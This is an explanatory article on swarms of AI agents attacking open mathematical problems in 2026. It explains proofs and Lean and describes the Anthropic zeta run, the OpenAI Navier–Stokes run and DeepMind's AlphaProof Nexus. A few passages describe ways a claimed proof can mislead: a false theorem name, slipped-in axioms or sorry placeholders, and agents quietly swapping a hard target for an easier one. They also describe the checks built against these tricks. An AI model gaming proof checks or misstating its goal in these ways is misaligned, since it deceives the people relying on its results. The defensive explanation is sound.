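# Mathematical research by swarms of AI agents, and how to judge the proofs they produce

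## Proofs, proof assistants and language model agents

In mathematical research by swarms of AI agents, dozens to thousands of copies of a language model work at the same time on an unsolved problem. A language model is a program trained to continue text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. AI laboratories and some individuals took up the practice in 2026. Their results range from a better bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread, to claimed solutions of problems that carry a $1 million prize. Much of this output is too long or too plentiful for people to read. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help, he released roughly 17 million lines of computer code, according to Hindustan Times, rather than a written proof in the usual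 sense.

### What a proof is, and how mathematicians come to accept one

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from definitions and established results, by steps that allow no exceptions. Testing examples is no substitute, however many one tests. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

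City Tech OpenLab gives its students a short, complete proof that the square of any odd integer is odd. By definition, an integer n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. Then n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. This is again twice an integer plus one, so n² is odd. The proof covers infinitely many cases because it never fixes a value for k. It is an *informal proof*, written in ordinary mathematical prose, and it relies on a reader to follow the algebra and fill in whatever the writer thought too obvious to state.

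Readers of research papers have to fill in much more themselves. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the mathematicians and philosophers De Toffoli and Duede say that published proofs are often incomplete, are full of unstated assumptions and quite often contain small mistakes. Most such mistakes do no harm, since an expert who notices one can repair it. Others invalidate the proof and are hard to see, as in a schoolbook example. Suppose a = b, with neither equal to zero. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², so (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancel a − b from both sides and a + b = b, which means that 2 = 1. Every step looks legitimate, but a − b is zero, so cancelling it means dividing by zero. In research, the similar error is typically to apply a theorem where one of its conditions fails, and that condition may be stated only in somebody else's paper.

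Longer proofs are more likely to contain an error. If an argument has 1,000 steps, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right independently of the others, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right. This figure doesn't estimate how many long proofs fail, because real steps are not independent and many errors can be repaired. But it shows why a reader can find each page convincing and still have reason to doubt the theorem.

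Mathematicians accept results mostly on trust. No researcher can personally check every result that new work depends on, as Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A journal sends a paper to referees, and other specialists go over it when they want to use it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has turned this custom into rules for its million-dollar prizes. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must be published in a qualifying outlet and generally accepted by mathematicians, and at least two years must pass after publication before the institute considers an award.

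The system works fairly well, but it can leave even an author unsure. Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), spent much of 2019 on the proof of one theorem and afterwards admitted to "some small lingering doubts" about it. In December 2020, he publicly asked for help in checking it by computer (Quanta Magazine, 2021). A team led by Johan Commelin did so and found that the proof needed only minor corrections.

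### What makes a problem open

A problem is open when mathematicians have stated it precisely and nobody has yet given an accepted proof or disproof. An open problem is not necessarily difficult. Generations of specialists have failed to solve some, while others have had hardly any serious attempts, so solutions to open problems vary in significance.

Most of the problems that AI systems have worked on come from three collections. The Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or passed on, some with a cash reward. The standard list contains well over a thousand. The OEIS conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue in which contributors note patterns that hold for every term computed so far but that no one has proved. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has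 offered $1 million each since 2000. Only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved before the claims of autumn 2026, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes.

### What Lean does

A *formal proof* is a proof in a computer language so strict that a program can check every step. A *proof assistant* provides such a language together with the checking program. Several exist, and nearly all the AI work of 2026 uses one of them, Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, introduces it with the theorem about odd squares. A slightly rewritten version looks like this:

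```
import Mathlib

def OddNumber (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem square_of_odd (n : Nat) (h : OddNumber n) :
    OddNumber (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  refine ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, ?_⟩
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The line that begins with `def` is a definition that turns any number n into the proposition "there is a k such that n = 2k + 1" (the symbol ∃ means "there is"). That proposition may be true or false. Lean First Steps (2024) illustrates this with Lean's standard notion of oddness, which gives a provable proposition for 13 and a false but equally well-formed one for 14.

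The theorem comes next, and everything before `:= by` is its *statement*: given a number n and the assumption `h` that n is odd, n × n is odd. The remaining four lines are the proof, and they follow the informal one closely. The first uses the assumption to get a number k with n = 2k + 1, and names that equation `hk`. The second supplies 2k² + 2k as the number needed to show that n × n is odd. The third replaces n with 2k + 1, which leaves an identity in k. The fourth proves that identity with `ring`, a small program for routine algebra.

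Lean checks the proof that `ring`, or any other helper program, produces. It expands the four lines into one object that contains every step, and passes that object to the *kernel*. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof resembles what an ordinary programming language does when it confirms that a variable declared as a number holds a number. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that only this small program has to be correct, however the proof came about. The kernel therefore checks a language model's proof in the same way as a professor's proof or a student's lucky guess.

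If the author had offered k² + k in the second line, the proof would have needed 4k² + 4k + 1 to equal 2k² + 2k + 1. This is false for k = 1, where the left side is 9 and the right side is 5. Lean would have reported an error at the last line and recorded no completed theorem.

The formal theorem is slightly narrower than the informal one. The informal proof covered all integers, including negative ones. The formal theorem uses `Nat`, Lean's name for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and therefore does not cover −3. The gap is harmless here, and a beginner could close it. But the kernel does not warn about it, because it has access only to the formal statement and not to what the author meant.

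### Mathlib, "sorry" and axioms

Few authors start from scratch. *Mathlib*, the shared library that the example loads in its first line, holds definitions and proved theorems on which any Lean user can build. De Moura put it at more than 270,000 theorems in 2.2 million lines, from over 750 contributors, as of May 2026. Its theorems save labour, and its definitions fix what words such as "prime" or "continuous" mean, in a form that many people have already examined and used. Shared definitions matter for judging a claim because the kernel requires a proof for a theorem but not for a definition, so Lean can accept a badly chosen definition. The main protection against this is scrutiny by other people.

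Lean also lets an author state a theorem without proving it, by writing `sorry` where the proof should go. The programming tutorial site Learn X in Y Minutes does this with the Collatz conjecture, which is an open problem. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. In the tutorial, the conjecture is a one-line `theorem` ending in `sorry`, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. The placeholder is useful for planning a long proof, since one can leave gaps and return to them, but Lean accepts it even when the statement is false.

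An *axiom* is a statement that Lean takes as given. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. One lets a proof pick a member from any nonempty collection, another treats two statements as equal when each implies the other, and the third makes objects equal once a construction has grouped them as equivalent. Users can also add their own axioms. *Axioms*, part of the reference text from Lean FRO (the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean), warns that this is risky and shows that a single false axiom can let an author prove 2 = 5 in steps the kernel accepts. Internally, `sorry` is also an axiom of this kind. Lean therefore tracks the axioms behind each theorem and can list them on request. The kernel's acceptance means only that the theorem follows from those axioms, so a theorem that depends on a false axiom may itself be false.

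The drawback of formal proof has always been the labour. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, reports that the large Lean projects of earlier years needed teams of volunteers to fill in details. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof is called the de Bruijn factor. The post adds that by September 2026 AI systems could generate Lean code, so people no longer had to write it themselves. This has reduced the labour of writing formal proofs much more than the labour of reading them. A reader who cannot follow Lean may have no idea what the generated file states, as one commenter under the post objected.

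### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in a text and continues it piece by piece. The pieces are called *output tokens*, and their number is a measure of how large a run was. A million output tokens come to roughly 750,000 English words. A model used this way can write out a proof, but it cannot run a calculation or look up a theorem.

An *agent* is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as to run some code, search the literature or submit a file to Lean. An ordinary program carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit. An agent that had offered k² + k for the odd-square theorem would receive Lean's error message and could use it in its next attempt. That attempt may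 be no better, but the agent can make many attempts, and the kernel can check each formal proof with little computation.

An agent works through one long text, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Hard problems exhaust this limit, and an agent that has spent hours on a poor idea still has all of that work in its text. *Subagents* partly solve this problem. The first agent describes one part of the task, and the program starts a new agent with only that description. The subagent returns a result that is usually much shorter than the work behind it. Several subagents can run at once. In Lean, the work can be divided quite precisely. For example, the first agent states five intermediate results, marks each with `sorry` in place of a proof, confirms that the main theorem follows from them, and assigns the five missing proofs to subagents. De Moura has described human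 collaboration in Lean in much the same way, with one mathematician planning the overall structure and others around the world filling in the missing proofs.

A *swarm* is many agents that work on the same problem at once and share their results. They can try dozens of approaches in parallel, and an observation made on one approach may help another. But if one agent reports an informal argument as proved and others build on it, all their work depends on that error, and copies of the same model may well be inclined to miss it.

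AI systems advanced quickly in mathematics. In July 2025 they reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Later that year, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that no AI system had yet taught mathematicians anything interesting they did not know. Lean FRO's history lists solutions of open Erdős problems in January 2026, nine more from Google DeepMind in May, and Anthropic's zeta function results in August. In September OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids, and in October it released hundreds of further results. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and, with Tristan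 Buckmaster of New York University, a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

### Four questions about a claimed proof

When someone announces a result of this kind, "is it correct?" runs several questions together, and different evidence bears on each.

*Is the statement the one claimed?* The Lean FRO manual page *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to distinguish the meaning of a theorem's statement from the validity of its proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even though it means something else. The name does not affect the kernel's check. Mathlib contains maintainer-checked statements of several famous conjectures, including the Riemann Hypothesis, but for most problems a person who knows both Lean and the subject has to compare the formal statement with the original. This comparison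 comes first because a correct proof of the wrong statement does not support the claim.

Checking whether an informal proof is valid takes expert readers and time. Checking a formal proof is largely a matter of running software and looking at the axioms, which someone without expertise in the subject can do. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release and checking that they were internally consistent, though he admits that he understood none of them.

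*Is the result new?* The odd-square theorem passes both tests above but is thousands of years old. Lean does not compare theorems with the literature, and a catalogue may list a problem as "open" only because its editors missed a paper. Checking a proof in Lean also does not show whether a new result is worth having. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, a former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

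*Does anyone understand it?* Until recently, the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning, and whoever had followed it could usually explain it. Proof assistants let people check a proof without understanding it. Commelin's team checked and even simplified Scholze's proof without fully understanding it, and days after Lean's checkers had accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede would not call such a result a proof, because in their view a proof has to be something that people can share and that gives them insight. Their definition is stricter than the one at the head of this section. Mathematicians can do without the insight if they need the Riemann Hypothesis only as a step in another argument, but not if they hoped to learn why the primes behave as they do.

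## Setting many agents to work on one open problem

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described one swarm run at length. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and ended with a lesser result about the Riemann zeta function. In September, OpenAI's agents ended with a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, using nearly 10,000 times as many output tokens as Anthropic's. Both accounts come from the companies that ran the agents. They are a good source for the order of events but a weaker one for how much the number of agents contributed.

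### The share of zeros on the critical line

The zeta function takes a complex number as its input. Such a number can be pictured as a point on a plane, with a horizontal position (its real part) and a height (its imaginary part). The points where the function equals zero are called its zeros. Mathematicians fully understand the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the others lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line of that strip, the *critical line*, where the real part is one half. The first three zeros above the horizontal axis, at heights of about 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01, are on this line. So are all the others in the strip that computers have located, but the strip contains infinitely many zeros.

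Number theorists have not been able to prove that all the zeros lie on the line, so they have tried to prove it for as large a share as they can. They look at the fraction of zeros up to a given height that lie on the line, and prove a minimum for that fraction as the height grows without limit. Selberg proved in 1942 that the minimum is above zero, Levinson raised it to a third in 1974, and Conrey passed two fifths in 1989. *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ*, by Pratt, Robles and colleagues, set the record that stood before the Anthropic run. Five twelfths is 41.67%, which some reports give as 41.6% and others as 41.7%. This is only the minimum that has been proved, and the true fraction could be much higher.

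In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised this floor to 67.2%.

### How Anthropic's run went

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. In the first session Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs without human editing, reports that this session ran about a thousand short-lived agents and left a list of 106 ideas that had passed their own tests.

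About ten days later, Sumner opened a second session with a one-line instruction to resume. One agent, the *coordinator*, exchanged messages with him and assigned work to subagents. It first reviewed the 106 ideas and found no partial proof among them. Each one restated a known theorem, was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, confirmed it only for finitely many cases, or was close to a tautology. From then on, the coordinator used the list only to tell subagents what not to repeat.

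The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote each subagent a *brief* that gave the target, the mathematical objects to use, the earlier reports to read and, usually, a forecast of the outcome. In nearly every research brief, it also required a control, which is a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is false. A supposed proof of the hypothesis that works equally well for such a function must contain a mistake. Each subagent could see its brief and the files named in it, but not the rest of the conversation.

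The coordinator launched 60 subagents, but only 58 ran because Sumner interrupted the session and cancelled the first two. The account groups them by the purpose they turned out to serve, though most were launched as attempts at the problem.

| What the subagent did | Number |
|---|---|
| Found a main step of the proof | 2 |
| Attempted the hypothesis, with no use in the result | 30 |
| Supplied material for the paper outside the main proof | 6 |
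| Produced other results or tools | 7 |
| Checked claims as a referee or by re-deriving them | 13 |
| Wrote the paper | 1 |
| Searched the literature | 1 |

In the first half hour the coordinator opened thirteen lines of attack, and a few hours later it sent five more agents to find out how far existing methods could go. All of them failed. According to the coordinator, the first substantial step of every route turned out to be as hard as the hypothesis itself. Sumner took the agreement as a sign of momentum, but the coordinator replied that identifying the obstacle was different from finding a way past it.

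Sumner then asked what steps would bring a proof closer. The coordinator listed six, from building a tool for testing ideas to proving the hypothesis itself, and Sumner told it to try them all at once. A subagent labelled R4 tried to construct an object whose existence would imply the hypothesis, but found that the natural candidate took negative values where it needed positive ones. The coordinator did not use this result for twelve hours. When Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions", it proposed using the negative values. If zeros off the line show up as negative quantities, a limit on the number of negative quantities would also limit the number of such zeros.

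The subagent that received this idea, E2, worked for three hours and 34 minutes. According to Anthropic's annotated transcript, *How the one-half result was found*, E2 could message other agents but contacted none, and it never used the internet. After about fifty minutes, it argued that the proposed approach would not work because the count in its brief was zero in every range it could compute. Later it reversed the idea, counted positive quantities, and claimed that at least half of the zeros are on the line.

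The coordinator's first message to Sumner about this claim was "my prior is that it's wrong." It sent three referees to look for an error, gave each a different part of the argument, and forbade them to read one another's work. One referee planted hundreds of artificial zeros off the line to see whether the method would wrongly certify zeros on the line. The method never did, but the referee found a gap in the write-up and proposed a repair. Another subagent re-derived the part about primes without reading E2's proof. In all, the subagents ran 2,400 shell commands and thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already published the result.

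While a paper on the one-half result was in preparation, Sumner wrote "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator saw two ways to do this and gave each to a subagent. One raised the bound only from 50% to 50.66%. The other ran experiments that contradicted an assumption in its instructions, and after about three hours it wrote a short inequality to disk. A technical fault stopped it four minutes later. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof and restarted the agent, which reached two thirds after eleven more minutes. The final draft came about 38 hours into a 54-hour session, which fits the "day and a half" in Anthropic's announcement. The two sessions together produced 31 million output tokens, or about 23 million words.

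At that point only copies of Claude had checked the argument. One referee was almost certain of the new inequality but gave the whole theorem only about a 40% chance of being correct. The coordinator recommended that a person read it next. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof, and Eric Easley worked with Claude on a Lean version.

From the logs, Sumner seems to have had more influence on the run than Anthropic's description implies. Anthropic describes his part as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) calls this way of using a model surprisingly informal. Sumner suggested the starting points of three of the early attacks, though none of them led to the result. More importantly, he chose the problem, set the target of two thirds, and kept the run going when the coordinator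 had no promising lead. The coordinator chose the lines of work, wrote the briefs and decided which claims needed referees.

### The idea of the proof

A formula of André Weil equates certain sums over the zeros with sums over the primes, so mathematicians can calculate some totals about the zeros without knowing where they are. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery used this kind of calculation to study how many zeros are *simple*, meaning that they occur only once. A zero can also be repeated, as in the equation (x − 3)² = 0, where 3 is a double solution.

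Suppose the Riemann hypothesis is true, and take a stretch of the critical line with 300 zeros, counting a double zero as two, a triple zero as three, and so on. A second total adds the square of each distinct zero's multiplicity, so a simple zero adds 1, a double zero 4 and a triple zero 9. Montgomery's calculation shows that the second total is at most about four thirds of the first, or 400 here (the ratio is exact only in the limit of great heights). If s of the 300 zeros are simple, the other 300 − s add at least 2(300 − s) to the second total, because a repeated zero adds at least twice as much to it as to the first. So s + 2(300 − s) ≤ 400, which gives s ≥ 200, and at least two thirds of the zeros are simple.

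Montgomery needed the Riemann hypothesis for one step. His calculation covers all pairs of zeros, including many he did not want. When all the zeros are on the critical line, the unwanted pairs contribute nothing negative, so he could drop them and still have an upper bound. Zeros off the line can make negative contributions, in which case dropping pairs is not valid. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, had already shown that the calculation itself holds without the hypothesis. Goldston and Suriajaya had also identified the possible negative terms as the remaining obstacle.

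Claude's argument keeps the unwanted pairs. It puts all the zeros in the stretch into one large matrix, a square table of numbers, and uses two totals of that matrix that the primes determine. A zero on the line contributes only a positive part. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs at the same height, and each pair contributes one positive and one negative part. The new inequality shows that such a pair uses up at least as much of the 400 as a double zero would. The sum above then works as before, except that s now counts zeros that are both simple and on the line.

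A better choice of weights lowers the ratio from 4/3 to about 1.3275, which gives a proportion of 2 − 1.3275, or 67.25%. The revised version of *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) obtains these figures for zeros that are both simple and on the critical line. The draft from the run had reached only one half for such zeros.

James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*) that the problem had needed a new idea and that this result seemed to provide one, but he saw no path from it to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a bound of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because the bound is on the limiting share of zeros that lie on the line. Perfect squares make up 10 of the first 100 whole numbers and 1,000 of the first million, so their share shrinks towards zero even though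 there are infinitely many of them. Zeros off the line could be similarly rare, and a single one would refute the hypothesis.

The paper by Claude describes two further limits of the method. The method's ingredients also hold for functions whose version of the Riemann hypothesis is false, so they cannot be enough to prove the hypothesis for the zeta function. And with the information about primes now available, arguments of this type cannot push the bound beyond about 68.2%, which is close to what the run achieved.

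### How OpenAI's run went

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure, internal friction (viscosity) and outside forces. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a *singularity* or a *blow-up*.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the run began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, within which they could exchange messages.

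The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements: in two of them the motion stays smooth, and in the other two it can break down. OpenAI assigned the two sides to separate groups. Proving smoothness and finding a breakdown need different constructions, so this split let the researchers pursue both without first choosing which outcome to expect, though they had to pay for both searches.

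They also gave the system some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and produced a proof that such a fluid can develop a singularity even without an outside force. After this success, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising of the large problems. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. During the run, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

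The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings, and wrote new prompts from them. The group that found the solution received such prompts and had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

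Across all the problems, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion output tokens. Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the messages and about 130 billion of the tokens. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, and the only other success OpenAI reported from the run was the Euler proof.

The agents' solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so closely that the outside force remains smooth. The problem's statements about breakdown allow a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had layered infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth enough for the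 prize problem, so the remaining task was to make the force smooth. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using a similar method, and a dispute over credit followed.

People steered this run much more than Sumner steered his. OpenAI's researchers chose the list of problems, assigned the opposite versions, added the easier problems, moved the agents, changed the model and decided when to pass findings between groups. The agents supplied the mathematics within those limits. The rumour also mattered, because the researchers learned from it that a large effort might succeed soon, which people working on an open problem rarely know.

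### What the runs cost

In August 2026, a month before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI had published ten results that cost far less. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists them:

- tighter limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space
- tighter limits on the size of error-correcting codes
- a proof that non-sofic groups exist, that is, infinite groups which finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense
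- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, about whether an algebra built from a group determines that group
- lower limits on the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent, a quantity similar to a determinant
- a theorem that the chance of winning many copies of a two-player quantum game at once falls exponentially
- a proof that even approximate answers to the closest vector problem, which is related to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, are hard to compute
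- Ehrhart's volume conjecture, on the largest convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior grid point
- a lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers, which settles Erdős problem 183
- results on two conjectures about networks that avoid given patterns, which settle Erdős problems 146 and 180.

An internal version of Astra found the arguments. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean proofs. OpenAI put the total price of the tokens needed to find solutions to "these problems" at roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem on average. This estimate uses the public prices of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and excludes the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, instead understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem.

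The $2,000 figure also leaves out failures, as Willison pointed out. If OpenAI had tried 1,000 problems at $200 each and solved ten, each solution would have cost $20,000. OpenAI didn't publish how many problems it tried or how many agents it used. The figure therefore shows that a solution can be cheap once a model is able to find it, but not what someone with a particular problem should expect to pay.

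The Navier–Stokes effort cost "millions of dollars", OpenAI executives said, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price. The 31 million tokens of the zeta run would cost about $1,550, although that run used a different company's model. These sums cover only the text that the models wrote. AI companies also charge for the large amount of text that agents read.

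### Why more attempts help, and when they stop helping

The simplest argument for a swarm is a calculation. Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if N attempts are independent they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. With N = 1,000 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 3,000 attempts, it is about 95%. By this calculation, a laboratory could solve almost any problem for which p is above zero if it could pay for enough agents.

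Real attempts are not independent. Copies of one model have the same training, so they draw on the same techniques, tend to try the same things first and miss the same possibilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the problem is within the model's reach at all, and that if it is, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001. But 1,000 attempts now give a total chance of only about 10%, because they will almost certainly succeed if the problem is within reach and cannot succeed otherwise. Another 9,000 attempts would add almost nothing.

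The early waves of the zeta run look much more like this second example. The agents started from different branches of mathematics and still ended at the same obstacle. Extra attempts help most when they differ, for example in approach, information or model. Both companies introduced such differences deliberately. Anthropic gave its agents separate briefs, while OpenAI used opposite versions of the problem and changed the model mid-run.

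Dependence between attempts can also help. R4's failure gave E2 an idea to work on, and the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler proof to work from. These later attempts had a better chance of success than the earlier ones, but the formula gives every attempt the same p. The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is hard when the proof is long.

### Choices in running a swarm

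A fixed budget allows many short attempts or a few long ones. Short attempts suit a problem where no approach looks best, and they can quickly expose a common obstacle. But both main steps of the zeta proof came from agents that spent more than three hours on one idea, and neither step traces back to the thousand short-lived agents of the first session. If E2 had stopped when its assigned approach yielded nothing, it would have reported only another failure. Long attempts are also risky, since an agent can spend hours on a mistaken premise or lose its work to a crash. Both companies started with a broad search and concentrated their effort after a partial success, which seems sensible when there is one to guide the choice.

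Sharing notes helps agents during a search because it saves repeated work and lets them learn from each other's failures. The zeta coordinator rarely read more than a subagent's final message, which may be why R4's finding went unused for half a day. When agents are checking a proof, keeping them separate is more valuable. Two referees of the one-half claim noticed the same gap, and the agent that re-derived the part about primes refuted the same false premise. Their agreement is stronger evidence because none of them had copied it from another.

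Even in a brief, a coordinator can share too much. The coordinator had told the agent behind the two-thirds step that one kind of argument was hopeless, but the agent succeeded with a version of it. OpenAI's arrangement is a reasonable compromise for a search. Agents talk freely within a group, and people pass findings between groups after each group has had time to develop its own approach.

Deciding when to stop is harder. After the first waves, the coordinator's assessment gave no reason to continue, but Sumner continued anyway, and it worked. This is weak evidence for persistence as a general rule, because companies have less reason to publish runs where persisting led nowhere. A budget set in advance limits the loss. A more sensitive rule is to continue as long as attempts fail in new ways, and to change direction when they keep hitting the same obstacle. Attempts in the zeta run were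 already hitting the same obstacle before the coordinator wrote E2's brief, and switching to a different target helped.

People are better placed to judge which target matters and how much money it deserves, but agents in the middle of the work may know better what is within reach. Sumner asked for the Riemann hypothesis, and the coordinator's brief to E2 set a bound on the share of zeros as the target. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research beyond solving the specific problems people give it. But agents that choose their own target may replace a hard question with an easier one that sounds similar. In this run the coordinator told Sumner plainly that the paper neither proved nor disproved the hypothesis. Anyone who runs a swarm should still compare the final claim with the original question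 rather than rely on being told.

### Many agents or one

None of this establishes that many agents do better than one strong agent with the same budget. Testing that would require giving a single agent the same model, tools and number of tokens, and repeating the comparison on many problems. Neither company reported such a test. OpenAI changed the number of agents, the model version and the information in the prompts between its Euler and Navier–Stokes successes, so its account cannot show whether 100 agents with the Euler proof and more time would have been enough.

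The clear advantage of a swarm is speed. One agent writing 100 tokens a second continuously would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's agents produced that many within 88 hours. A laboratory that has heard others may be close to a solution therefore has a strong reason to use many agents, even if each token contributes less to the proof.

The evidence from the zeta run is mixed. A single agent working on one long task made each of the two decisive steps, which favours depth. But the first of those agents started from a question that arose from R4's failure, and eight other agents checked the two claims or the paper and found a gap. One agent might have done all of this in sequence, though it would have been refereeing its own work with its earlier reasoning still in view.

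This run is also small enough for a direct comparison. At 100 tokens a second, one agent could write 31 million tokens in about three and a half days. An experimenter could give one group of agents E2's brief and R4's files, a second group only the brief, and a third only Sumner's original request, then count how often each group reaches the bound. The models would have to predate August 2026 or work without access to the published proof, since otherwise they could look it up.

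## Searching with the proof checker in the loop

In the zeta and Navier–Stokes runs, the agents found an argument in prose and the Lean version came afterwards. A swarm can also write Lean from the start, so that the checker tests every attempt and its error messages shape the next one. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof Nexus to work this way and ran it on several hundred open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes four designs for the system, labelled A to D.

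### The loop

A person supplies a Lean file that states the target theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and marks the parts of the file that the agent may change. The statement lies outside those parts. In design A, the simplest, the agent then follows this procedure:

1. Open a new session with the language model and show it the current file.
2. Let the model edit the file. Lean compiles the result and returns any errors, which the model uses to choose its next edit. Repeat until the model ends the session.
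3. Check with a separate program that the file compiles, that the theorem's statement is unchanged and that the agent has not slipped in an axiom. If the file fails, go back to the version from before the session.
4. If no `sorry` remains, stop and return the proof.
5. Otherwise, have the model add a comment on what it has learned, and return to step 1 with the new file, unless the budget has run out.

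Only the file passes from one session to the next, so a long search does not exceed the model's context window, and a bad session leaves at most a short comment in the file.

The agent can make partial progress by deriving the theorem from lemmas it has marked `sorry`. But Lean doesn't check whether those lemmas are true or any easier to prove than the theorem.

The person can also leave a value open, such as whether the answer is "true" or "false". In one optimisation problem, the open value was the schedule of step sizes in an algorithm. The agent found a schedule and a proof that the algorithm converges faster than earlier work had shown.

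Design A runs several of these agents at once on the same file. They share nothing, and all of them stop when one succeeds.

### Adding a specialist and a shared population

In Design B, the agent can also send any gap in its file to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained on olympiad-style problems in Lean. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof is useful because it shows that the agent's plan cannot work as written.

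Design C lets the agents build on each other's work. Whenever a session ends with a file that compiles, the agent adds that file, called a *proof sketch*, to a shared database. New sessions start from sketches in the database. Design D combines the database with AlphaProof and normally runs ten agents at a time.

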